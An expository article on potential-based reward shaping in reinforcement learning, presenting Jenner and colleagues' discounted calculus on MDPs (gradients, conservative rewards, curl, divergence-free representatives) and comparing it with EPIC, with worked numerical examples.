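# Potential-based reward shaping as a gradient on Markov decision processes

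## Potential shaping and the discounted gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and potential shaping is the best-known way to get from one such function to another. It gives every state of the environment a number, called the potential, and adds to each step's reward a term that depends only on the potentials before and after the step.

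Potential shaping takes its name from physics, where the work needed to lift a weight depends on its starting and ending heights, not the route between them. To explain why shaping behaves like a potential in this sense, *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops a version of calculus that includes discounting, in which potential shaping is the gradient of the potential.

### Markov decision processes

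The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. It also has a starting distribution over states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R, which assigns the number R(s,a,s') to a step from s to s' by action a.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

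R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. From here on, we assume that γ is below 1, trajectories run forever, and no reward exceeds some constant C in absolute value. The return is then at most C/(1 − γ) in absolute value. A task that ends also satisfies these assumptions if its final state loops back to itself.

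### Why anyone shapes rewards

In many tasks the reward is sparse. An agent in a maze may get 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else, so it wanders for a long time before it can learn anything. The obvious remedy is to add a second reward for apparent progress, but this can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal. The extra reward looked reasonable, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect it repeatedly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a soccer player with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to keep touching and releasing it instead of trying to win.

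Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules such loops out. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R(s,a,s') by

R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A high potential might mark states close to the goal. The agent gains reward when it moves to such a state and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. The set of optimal policies therefore stays the same for every choice of Φ, even a poor one. Conversely, no other additive term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar invariance result to Porteus in 1975.

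Shaping that preserves the optimal policy does not necessarily speed up learning. In the 1999 experiments, potentials built from distances and subgoals cut learning time substantially, but later evidence is more mixed. Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential, but finding those values already requires solving the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead used a multiple of the agent's current value estimates, which sped up training on a suite of 40 Atari games. The multiple that worked best overall was about 2, although their convergence proof covers only a range of multiples below 1. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed, though the results were much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based terms than to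 that of ordinary shaping terms.

Adding a constant c to every potential adds (γ − 1)c to every reward, so the differences in value between policies stay the same. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found that a well-chosen constant makes shaping more effective, because the agent's early exploration depends on how the shaping rewards compare with its initial value estimates.

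### Transition graphs, gradients and line integrals

Jenner and colleagues express shaping as calculus on a transition graph, which keeps only the MDP's states, allowed transitions, and discount factor. The states are nodes, and each allowed transition (s,a,s') is a directed edge. Two states may have several edges between them, one for each action that can lead from the first to the second. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so a path can always continue.

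The graph records which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. An MDP is compatible with the graph if it gives probability zero to every transition missing from the graph. It may also give probability zero to transitions that are in the graph. For instance, in a two-by-two grid, the graph might forbid diagonal jumps and put a wall between the two squares on the left. A compatible MDP must also forbid these moves, and it may add another wall.

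Mathematicians already had a calculus for graphs. Its gradient takes a function on the nodes and produces a function on the edges, namely the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). Jenner and colleagues insert the discount factor:

(grad Φ)(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is the same as the shaping term. In vector calculus, a gradient turns a scalar field, such as height, into a vector field, such as slope. Here it turns a potential into a reward function. The analogy makes some sense because a reward function gives each state a list of numbers, one for each combination of action and next state.

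In physics, a line integral adds up a force along a path. Its discounted counterpart adds up the reward R along a trajectory τ, weighting the step at time t by γ^t. This sum is the return, so the calculus expresses shaping as a gradient and the agent's objective as an expected line integral.

The integral of a gradient is easy to work out. Over two steps it is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

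The potential of the middle state enters once with each sign and drops out. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of a longer path, and over T steps the sum telescopes to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the shaping rewards along an infinite path sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence s₀, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking, whatever the transition dynamics. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy that fell short of the optimum by 0.1 still does.

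This argument relies on the infinite horizon. If the discounted sum stops when an episode ends at time T, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains and can favour one ending over another. The standard fix, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

### Conservative reward functions

In physics, a force field is conservative if its line integral along a path depends only on the path's endpoints. Infinite paths have no end, so Jenner and colleagues instead call a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return. They prove in Proposition 2 that the gradient of any bounded potential is conservative, and that every conservative reward function arises in this way.

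The telescoping sum already proves one direction, because every infinite path from s₀ returns −Φ(s₀). For the other, suppose that R is conservative and define Φ(s) as minus the return of any infinite path from s. The choice of path makes no difference, since they all have the same return. Now take an edge from s to s' by action a, and use for s the path that crosses this edge first and then follows the path chosen for s'. Its return is R(s,a,s') plus γ times the return from s', so

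−Φ(s) = R(s,a,s') − γΦ(s').

Rearranging gives R(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the gradient of Φ. The potential is bounded because returns never exceed C/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states a closely related result for pairs of reward functions. Potential shaping corresponds exactly to shifting the return of all trajectories from a state by a constant, which is minus the potential of that state.

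A graph with two states, A and B, illustrates all of this numerically. It has one edge for each ordered pair of states, including a loop at each state. The discount factor is γ = 1/2, and the potential Ψ has values Ψ(A) = 0 and Ψ(B) = 2.

| Step | Calculation | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| A→A | ½·0 − 0 | 0 |
| A→B | ½·2 − 0 | 1 |
| B→A | ½·0 − 2 | −2 |
| B→B | ½·2 − 2 | −1 |

An agent that starts in A and stays there has a discounted return of 0. If it moves to B and stays there, its return is 1 − ½ − ¼ − ⅛ − … = 0. If it alternates between the two states, its return is 1 − 1 + ¼ − ¼ + … = 0. An agent that starts in B has a return of −2 if it moves to A and stays there, and −1 − ½ − ¼ − … = −2 if it stays in B. Negating these returns gives the original potentials, Ψ(A) = 0 and Ψ(B) = 2.

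A naive bonus, by contrast, gives 1 for the step A→B and 0 for everything else. Staying in A then returns 0, moving to B and staying there returns 1, and moving back and forth between the two returns 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …, or 4/3. This is a small version of the bicycle problem, which no potential can produce.

The same table shows a limit of the comparison with vector fields. Jenner and colleagues explain that the proper counterpart of a function on edges is a cochain, an object from topology that changes sign when an edge is reversed. Rewards need not change sign in this way. In the table, the value for A→B is 1 but the value for B→A is −2, and the loop at B has −1 where the sign rule would require 0. With γ = 1 the shaping terms would obey the rule, but most other reward functions would still break it.

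### Why the potential must be bounded

On a finite set of states every potential is bounded and the condition costs nothing. It matters on infinite graphs. Jenner and colleagues give an example whose states are the integers: from 0 the agent can step to 1 or to −1, and after that every step takes it one further from 0 on the same side. (The rule as they print it, |s'| = |s| + 1, would also allow a jump from 1 to −2, which the example has to exclude.)

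In another example with γ = 1/2, every step to the right has a reward of 1 and every step to the left has a reward of 0. Going right returns 2 and going left returns 0, so this reward function is not conservative, and adding it to another reward function could change the best action at 0. It is still the gradient of a potential Φ, which is 0 at zero and at all negative states and Φ(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2 at each positive n, giving the values 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. Because the potential roughly doubles with each step while γ^T halves, the boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) tends to 2 instead of vanishing.

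This graph also shows why the definition of "conservative" uses infinite paths. Jenner and colleagues consider a version closer to physics, which compares finite paths with the same start, end and length (the lengths must match because of discounting). Every conservative reward function passes this weaker test, since one can attach the same infinite tail to both paths and then cancel it. But the integer graph has at most one path between any two states, so every reward function on it passes, including the one that rewards the agent only for going right.

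### The gauge analogy and its limits

Potential shaping can also be compared to a gauge transformation in Lagrangian mechanics. A function called the Lagrangian corresponds to the reward, and its integral over time, the "action" (unrelated to an agent's actions), corresponds to the return. A physical system follows a path that makes this integral stationary, much as an optimal trajectory maximises the return. A gauge transformation adds the time derivative of some function Φ to the Lagrangian. This changes the integral only by a boundary term from the two ends of the path, so the motion stays the same. Shaping similarly adds a discounted derivative, γf(t+1) − f(t), to the reward.

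The analogy suggests generalisations. In mechanics, a potential may depend on time as well as position. Letting Φ depend on time here gives the shaping term γΦ(s',t+1) − Φ(s,t), which Devlin and Kudenko introduced in 2012. Letting Φ depend on actions gives terms such as γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), where a' is the next action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed these in 2003.

Jenner and colleagues call the analogy "far from perfect". Time in an MDP is discrete, so results such as the Euler–Lagrange equations, which describe motion in classical mechanics, do not carry over easily. Classical mechanics is also deterministic, whereas an agent maximises an average over random outcomes. This randomness has little effect on shaping itself, because the telescoping sum holds on each trajectory.

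Action-dependent potentials cause more trouble because the leftover term −Φ(s,a) depends on the agent's choice of first action, while the derivation holds the whole first transition fixed. Suppose two actions have values 1 and 0 and potentials 2 and 0. Their shaped values are −1 and 0, so the agent picks the worse action unless it adds the potential back before choosing.

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any reward-like advice into an action-dependent potential, learned while the agent trains. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, nothing needs to be added back. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the term to add back is the current potential, which soon stops being zero, so the conversion can alter the optimal policy. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method failed to converge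 to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while the corrected method found it. With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

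## When potential shaping is the only safe addition

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping is the only additive term that is safe under all transition dynamics. How useful this result is depends on what "all dynamics" includes, and Jenner and colleagues showed that a much smaller set of dynamics is enough to rule out every other term.

### The 1999 theorem

Suppose a designer adds a term F(s,a,s') to the reward. The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper about feature selection, restates in an appendix:

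- **Sufficiency.** If F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, then every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it.
- **Necessity.** If no such Φ exists, then there are transition dynamics and a reward function R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

Telescoping already gives the first half. Slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* prove it another way, through the Bellman equation. Let Q*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

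Q*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s') + γ max Q*(s',a')],

where the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s',a') − Φ(s'))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal values after shaping. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in s, so the best action doesn't change.

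The necessity half assumes that nothing is known about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other and the transition graph is complete. (It also assumes at least two actions, since an agent with only one has nothing to decide.) In practice, a designer nearly always knows something about the dynamics.

The complete graph of a ten-by-ten gridworld with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 edges. If the agent can only stay put or move to a neighbouring square, but any action might slip in any direction, 1,840 edges remain. The designer may not know where the walls are or how often the agent slips, but does know that it cannot teleport. By the 1999 theorem, if a term is not potential shaping, some dynamics make it unsafe. Those dynamics might need one of the other 38,160 edges, in which case the term could still be safe on every grid where the agent cannot teleport.

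### What counts as safe

Jenner and colleagues handle partial knowledge by defining safety relative to a transition graph. A reward function F is optimality-preserving if adding it to any reward function R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every MDP compatible with the graph.

An easier way to check this is to set R = 0, which makes every policy optimal. If F preserves optimality, every policy must also be optimal under F alone, so all policies have the same expected return under F. Conversely, if all policies have the same expected return under F in each compatible MDP, adding F shifts every policy's return by the same constant and cannot change their order.

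Suppose F fails this test and two policies have different returns under F in some compatible MDP. Let R = −F/2. The optimal policies under R are those with the lowest return under F. Adding F changes the reward to F/2, so the optimal policies become those with the highest return under F. No policy is optimal under both rewards, which is the kind of failure the 1999 theorem describes.

The definition requires one fixed function F to work for every R and for all dynamics the graph allows. Doubling the reward does not qualify, because it amounts to adding F = R, which is harmless for that R but not for others. Similarly, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes further changes that are harmless once the dynamics are fully known.

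Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the necessity half does not mean all useful shaping must come from a potential. He describes several methods that use no potential, or at least no ordinary one. Generalized Reward Matching, which Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 for tasks that end, subtracts every bonus before the end of the episode, so the discounted bonuses add up to zero. Its correction depends on the history of earlier bonuses, not just on the current transition. A 2025 method from the same group, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, uses the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus whenever it would change which action is best. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, this kept the benefit of exploration bonuses where earlier potential-style corrections did no better than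 unshaped exploration. This method's guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies. Neither method contradicts the theorem, because neither adds a fixed F(s,a,s') that has to suit every reward function.

### Distinguishing actions and Theorem 3

Even with a fixed F, some graphs have safe additions other than potential shaping. Suppose a state s leads to either x or y, both absorbing with reward 0 forever, and let F be 1 on the branch to x and 0 on the branch to y. The return from s is then 1 along one branch and 0 along the other, so F is not conservative. But if each state has only one action, chance picks the branch and there is only one policy, so F cannot change which policy is optimal.

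Now suppose the agent has two actions in s, one for each branch, and R = −F/2. Without F, going to x returns −½ and going to y returns 0, so y is better. With F, x returns ½ and y still returns 0, so the same F now changes the optimal action from y to x.

Jenner and colleagues therefore require the transition graph to have distinguishing actions. This means that whenever s can lead to two different states s' and s'', there are two different actions a and a' such that a can lead from s to s' and a' can lead from s to s''. The actions need not lead to those states reliably, as long as some compatible MDP would let the agent pick between s' and s''.

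Their Theorem 3 states that every conservative reward function is optimality-preserving, and that the converse also holds on a graph with distinguishing actions. Since conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials, bounded potential shaping is the only safe addition on such a graph. The slippery grid above is one example, so ruling out teleportation there gives the designer no new safe terms.

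The published proof of the converse takes two infinite trajectories σ and τ from the same state s₀ and tries to fit both into one deterministic MDP, where each of their transitions happens with certainty. Suppose this works. Since F is optimality-preserving, every action is optimal under F, including the first action of σ. If V* denotes the optimal value under F, then

V*(s₀) = F(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γV*(s₁).

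The same holds at s₁, s₂ and so on. If we substitute repeatedly, the discounted remainder goes to zero, so V*(s₀) is the return of σ. By the same reasoning, V*(s₀) is also the return of τ, so the two returns are equal and F is conservative.

The two trajectories may conflict, however. They might take the same action in the same state but arrive in different places, which a deterministic MDP cannot allow. The proof then replaces one of the actions with a distinguishing action. The swap does not affect the return, because an optimality-preserving F cannot depend on the action. (If two actions both led from s to s' with certainty and F paid more for one of them, policies using the other would not be optimal.)

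### A gap in the proof and a repair

Swapping actions resolves a conflict between two next states, but a trajectory can return to the same state many times and go to a different next state each time. For example, a complete graph with states A, B and C and two actions, each of which can lead anywhere, has distinguishing actions. The trajectory A→B→A→C→A→A goes from A to B, to C and back to A itself. In a deterministic MDP, two actions can lead from A to at most two of these states, so no relabelling of the actions makes the trajectory possible. The definition of distinguishing actions only guarantees two actions for each pair of next states, not a separate action for every next state.

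The theorem still holds, at least on finite graphs, by an argument that is not in the paper. If F is optimality-preserving, then for any fixed compatible dynamics, all policies have the same expected return under F. This is true from every starting state s, because the definition covers every starting distribution, including one that always picks s. The value V(s) of each state is therefore the same for every policy.

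V also does not depend on the dynamics. Suppose we change the dynamics for one action a in one state s, so that a leads somewhere else the graph allows. If s has another available action b, a policy that always chooses b in s never uses the altered action, so its values stay the same. All policies share the same values both before and after the change, so V stays the same too. On a finite graph, a finite number of such changes turns any allowed dynamics into any other, so V is the same for all of them.

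Now take any edge (s,a,s') and choose dynamics in which a leads from s to s' with certainty. A policy that takes a in s has

V(s) = F(s,a,s') + γV(s').

So F(s,a,s') = V(s) − γV(s'), which is the gradient of the potential Φ = −V. The values V are bounded, so F is conservative.

(On a countably infinite graph the changes can go in two batches. Set aside one action in every state that has a choice and alter all the others, then alter the ones set aside. The assumption that F is bounded keeps V bounded.)

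This argument doesn't need the full condition of distinguishing actions. It only needs two available actions, leading anywhere, in each state that has more than one possible next state. Distinguishing actions imply this weaker condition, but the converse is false. Suppose an agent can pull the lever of a slot machine, which leads to "win" or "lose", or walk away, which leads to "street". Only the lever leads to "win" and "lose", so the graph has no distinguishing actions for this pair. The weaker condition still holds because the agent has two actions.

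The example also shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose all three outcomes are absorbing with reward 0, and F adds 1 for winning, 0 for losing and f for walking away. If the lever wins with probability p, pulling it has an expected return of p. F preserves optimality only if f = p, and no single f can satisfy this for every p from 0 to 1. If the designer knew that p = 0.3, however, setting f = 0.3 would make F harmless, even though it is not conservative.

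Jenner and colleagues leave open whether potential shaping remains the only optimality-preserving addition under weaker assumptions than theirs. The argument above shows that it does under one weaker assumption, though probably not the weakest. Suppose the fork with one action in s is preceded by a state u, from which the agent can go to s or straight to y. The fork still has only one action, so the condition fails, but F can no longer assign 1 to one branch and 0 to the other. The value of going to s would depend on the unknown odds, while the value of going straight to y would not, so no rewards on the two edges from u could keep the choices equal under all dynamics. Only potential shaping is safe here too. A necessary and sufficient condition would have to depend on which chance events the agent can avoid, as well as how many actions each state has.

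### Curl and diamonds

Checking directly whether a reward function is conservative means comparing infinitely many infinite trajectories. Vector calculus has a local test for conservative fields, the curl, which measures how much a field circulates around a point. A conservative field has zero curl, and the converse holds if every loop in the region can be shrunk to a point without leaving the region.

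Jenner and colleagues build their version from diamonds. A diamond is a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end, say from s₀ through s₁ to s₂ and from s₀ through s₁' to s₂. The curl of R on this diamond is the difference between the two returns:

R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) − R(s₀,a₀',s₁') − γR(s₁',a₁',s₂).

For a gradient, both paths give γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), so the curl is zero. But zero curl does not guarantee a gradient. In the two-action fork, F reverses the optimal choice, yet the curl is zero everywhere because the branches to x and y never meet again, so they form no diamond on which to compare them.

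A non-zero curl isn't always harmful either. Suppose each state again has only one action, but x and y both lead to a state z. The two paths from s to z now form a diamond on which F has a curl of 1. The agent still has no choices to make, so F is harmless.

A graph is diamond-complete if any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common state in one more step. Missing diamonds correspond to holes in a region. By Theorem 4, a reward function with zero curl on a diamond-complete graph is conservative. A conservative reward function has zero curl on any graph.

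The proof fills the area between two infinite paths with diamonds. Let σ pass through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let τ pass through s₀, s₁', s₂' and so on. The first row is a single diamond, which completes the first steps of σ and τ and closes at some state m. The second row has two diamonds, one completing the transitions from s₁ to s₂ and m, and the other completing the transitions from s₁' to m and s₂'. Continuing this way, row i has i diamonds.

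We now add up the curls, multiplying those in row i by γ^(i−1). The edge from s₁ to m appears in the first row as the second step of the diamond, with a factor of γ. It appears again in the second row as a first step, with a factor of γ from the row and the opposite sign, so the two terms cancel. Every other interior edge cancels in the same way. After N rows, the sum is the difference between the returns of σ and τ over N steps, plus the lower boundary of the last row. This boundary has 2N edges, each with a factor of γ^N. If no reward exceeds C in absolute value, the boundary contributes at most 2Nγ^N C, which goes to zero as N grows. With γ = 0.9 and 100 rows, the bound is about 0.005C. So if every curl is zero, the two infinite returns are equal.

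Graphs on which the agent can undo every move are diamond-complete for a simple reason: any two transitions from s₀ can close at s₀ itself, by going back. The curl test then only has to compare round trips. For each state s, all two-step trips to a neighbour and back must have the same return, c(s). For two neighbours s and s', leaving out the actions, this gives

R(s,s') + γR(s',s) = c(s) and R(s',s) + γR(s,s') = c(s').

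Solving for R(s,s') gives

R(s,s') = (c(s) − γc(s')) / (1 − γ²).

This is the gradient of Φ(s) = −c(s)/(1 − γ²), so on these graphs one can compute the potential directly from the round trips. In the two-state table from the previous section, where γ = ½, both round trips from B return −1.5, and the formula gives −(−1.5)/0.75 = 2, which is the potential of B. The naive bonus in that section fails the test because the trip from A to B and back returns 1, while staying in A for two steps returns 0.

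An absorbing goal breaks this pattern, even in an ordinary maze. Take a corridor with the goal at its left end, where the agent must step left or right each turn and cannot leave the goal. Let F be 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. Its curl is zero on every diamond, even though heading for the goal and wandering forever have different returns. No diamond contains both a step into the goal and a step away from it, because the two steps cannot lead to the same place one move later. If the agent could step back out of the goal, the round trip through it would return 1 and the round trip in the other direction would return 0, so the curl would be nonzero.

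## Choosing one reward function from each equivalence class

Two reward functions that differ by a gradient have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics. All the reward functions that potential shaping can turn into one another form an equivalence class, and for questions about optimal behaviour only the class matters. But a class is awkward to compute with, because it is infinite and its members can look very different. On the earlier two-state graph with γ = ½, the naive bonus is 0, 1, 0, 0 for the steps A→A, A→B, B→A and B→B. Adding the gradient of Ψ gives 0, 2, −2, −1, which is equivalent to the original but far from it under an ordinary distance.

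One way to compare two reward functions is to search the equivalence class of one for the member nearest to the other. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on a simple task where a point moves along a line, and it took 31 hours. Their own method, which uses a fixed rule to pick one canonical representative from each class and compares only those, took less than two hours.

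*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) looks instead for the member of a class that people can most easily interpret. It represents the potential with a neural network and adjusts the network to minimise a cost function. The rule that Jenner and colleagues propose also minimises a cost function, the weighted sum of squared rewards, but they derive it using the divergence.

### Divergence as the partner of the gradient

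In vector calculus, the divergence of a field at a point measures how much more flows out than in. On a graph with discounting, it isn't obvious where the discount factor should go. Jenner and colleagues settle this by deriving the divergence from the gradient, requiring the two to be related on a transition graph as they are in vector calculus. There, integration by parts shows that the integral of (grad f)·v equals minus the integral of f·(div v), if the functions vanish far away.

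This needs a way to multiply two potentials, or two reward functions, and get a number. Give every state s a weight ν(s) and every transition t a weight w(t), all strictly positive, and assume for now that the graph is finite. The inner products are

⟨Φ,Ψ⟩ = Σ ν(s)Φ(s)Ψ(s) and ⟨R,Q⟩ = Σ w(t)R(t)Q(t),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over transitions. The squared norm ‖R‖² is ⟨R,R⟩, the weighted sum of squared rewards. Two reward functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero.

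The divergence is then the only linear operator that satisfies

⟨R, grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩

for every R and Φ. In the language of linear algebra, it is the negative adjoint of the gradient. To get a formula, write out the left side as the sum of w(t)R(t)(γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) over all transitions. Each transition out of a state s contributes −w(t)R(t) to the coefficient of Φ(s), and each transition into s contributes γw(t)R(t). Matching this with the right side gives

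(div R)(s) = (1/ν(s)) · [Σ w(t)R(t) over transitions out of s − γ Σ w(t)R(t) over transitions into s].

So the divergence is the outgoing flow of reward minus the discounted incoming flow. A loop at s counts in both sums. For the naive bonus with all weights equal to 1, the only rewarded transition goes from A to B, so the divergence is 1 at A and −½ at B.

### The Laplacian

Taking the gradient of a potential and then the divergence of the result gives the Laplacian, Δ = div grad, which turns one potential into another. On the two-state graph it is

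(ΔΦ)(A) = −1.5Φ(A) + Φ(B) and (ΔΦ)(B) = Φ(A) − 1.5Φ(B).

With γ = 1 this construction gives the ordinary graph Laplacian, which has no inverse because it sends every constant potential to zero. Discounting usually makes the Laplacian invertible. Lemma 6 of the paper states that this holds on a finite graph if γ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop, meaning a path from the state back to itself.

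To see why, suppose ΔΦ = 0. The definition of the divergence gives

‖grad Φ‖² = −⟨ΔΦ, Φ⟩ = 0,

so grad Φ is zero and Φ(s) = γΦ(s') on every transition. Following a loop of k steps from s back to s gives Φ(s) = γ^k Φ(s), which forces Φ(s) = 0. The Laplacian therefore sends only the zero potential to zero, and on a finite graph that makes it invertible.

The loop condition is stronger than necessary. For instance, it fails in a maze with a starting room that the agent cannot re-enter. But if every state has an outgoing transition, as we have assumed so far, we can follow any infinite path from s and get Φ(s) = γ^T Φ(s_T) for every T. The right side shrinks to zero as T grows, so Φ(s) = 0 again. A nonzero potential can have zero gradient only if some state has no outgoing transition. For example, if the graph is a single edge from s to t, the potential with Φ(t) = 1 and Φ(s) = γ has zero gradient.

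### Splitting a reward function in two

Theorem 7 states that every reward function R splits in exactly one way into

R = C(R) + grad Φ,

where C(R) has zero divergence and is orthogonal to grad Φ. With an invertible Laplacian, we can construct the split directly. Choose Φ = Δ⁻¹(div R) and let C(R) be what remains after subtracting its gradient. Then

div C(R) = div R − ΔΦ = 0.

Orthogonality follows from the definition of the divergence, since ⟨C(R), grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div C(R), Φ⟩ = 0. To prove uniqueness, suppose R splits in two ways. The difference between the two divergence-free parts is both divergence-free and a gradient, so it is orthogonal to itself and its norm is zero. Because all the weights are positive, the two parts are equal.

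The theorem also holds when the Laplacian has no inverse, because the gradients form a subspace of the reward functions, and in finite dimensions any vector is the sum of a part in a given subspace and a part orthogonal to it. Different potentials may then give the same gradient, but the gradient in the decomposition is still unique. The Helmholtz decomposition in vector calculus similarly splits a vector field in three-dimensional space into a divergence-free part and a gradient.

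Adding grad Ψ to R changes only the gradient part of R, so all members of an equivalence class have the same C(R). C(R) is also the only divergence-free member of the class. Physicists call choosing a representative in this way gauge fixing.

C(R) also has the smallest norm in its class. Every other member is C(R) plus some gradient, and since the two are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖C(R) + grad Φ‖² = ‖C(R)‖² + ‖grad Φ‖².

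Within an equivalence class, the norm is smallest when the gradient component is zero, so the representative C(R) has norm at most that of R. Because C is linear, C(R) − C(R') equals C(R − R'), whose norm is at most that of R − R'. Taking representatives therefore never increases distances, and an error in a reward function is no larger in its representative.

For the naive bonus, the potential must satisfy −1.5Φ(A) + Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(A) − 1.5Φ(B) = −0.5. The solution is Φ(A) = −0.8 and Φ(B) = −0.2.

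| Step | R | grad Φ | C(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| A→B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B→A | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| B→B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Squared norm | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The squared norms of C(R) and the subtracted gradient add up to the squared norm of R. At A, the outgoing rewards of C(R) sum to −0.1 and the incoming ones to −0.2, so the divergence is −0.1 − ½(−0.2) = 0. If we start instead from the shaped version 0, 2, −2, −1, whose squared norm is 9, the potential becomes −0.8 at A and 1.8 at B, which is Φ + Ψ. Subtracting its gradient leaves the same C(R).

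The example also shows that the smallest representative is not always the easiest to read. The naive bonus has one nonzero reward, while C(R) has four.

### How EPIC chooses

Gleave and colleagues had already proposed a rule of their own as part of EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, a distance between reward functions. Their rule uses one probability distribution over states and another over actions. With S and S' drawn independently from the first and A from the second, the canonical form is

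C_EPIC(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

The rule adds γm(s') − m(s) − γM to each reward, where m(s) is the average reward on leaving s for a random next state and M is the average of m over all states. With uniform distributions, the naive bonus has m(A) = ½, m(B) = 0 and M = ¼. Its canonical form is −0.375 for A→A, 0.375 for A→B, 0.125 for B→A and −0.125 for B→B. The squared norm of this form is 0.3125, slightly above the minimum of 0.3.

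Neither paper works out how the two rules differ, but the difference can be calculated on a complete graph where each transition has weight p(s)q(a)p(s'), with p and q as EPIC's distributions over states and actions. Averaging the EPIC form over the transitions out of s gives m(s) + γM − m(s) − γM = 0, so EPIC makes the mean outgoing reward zero at every state. With the same weights, zero divergence means that the mean outgoing reward at each state equals γ times the mean incoming reward. In the table above, the mean outgoing reward at A is −0.05 and the mean incoming reward is −0.1.

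EPIC's correction is also the gradient of a familiar quantity. Imagine a world where every action leads to a random state drawn from p, and an agent that picks its actions at random from q. Its expected return from s is

V(s) = m(s) + γM/(1 − γ),

and γV(s') − V(s) works out to exactly γm(s') − m(s) − γM. For the naive bonus, V is 0.75 at A and 0.25 at B. The divergence-free rule adds the gradient of −Φ instead, which is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B.

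Shaping by Φ lowers the value of any policy at s by Φ(s), so adding the gradient of V cancels the shaping term, which is why EPIC ignores shaping. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same argument to build canonical forms from the value function of any fixed policy. It also points out that these values can be computed in a different environment from the one the agent trains in, chosen to make the computation easy. EPIC's world of random jumps is such an environment.

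EPIC can increase distances. Applying it to C(R) gives the same result as applying it to R, because the two differ only by shaping. This raises the squared norm of C(R) from 0.3 to 0.3125, moving it slightly further from the zero reward function.

### Rewards for impossible transitions

Jenner and colleagues' main objection to EPIC is that its averages over random jumps include transitions the agent can never make, and somebody has to invent rewards for them. Suppose the agent cannot stay in A. The reward for A→A then does not affect its behaviour, but EPIC still uses it. If the invented reward is 0, the canonical reward for A→B is 0.375, as before. If it is 1, m(A) rises to 1 and M to ½, and the canonical reward for A→B becomes 1 − 1 − ¼ = −0.25. Jenner and colleagues warn that invented rewards can make distances unreasonably large.

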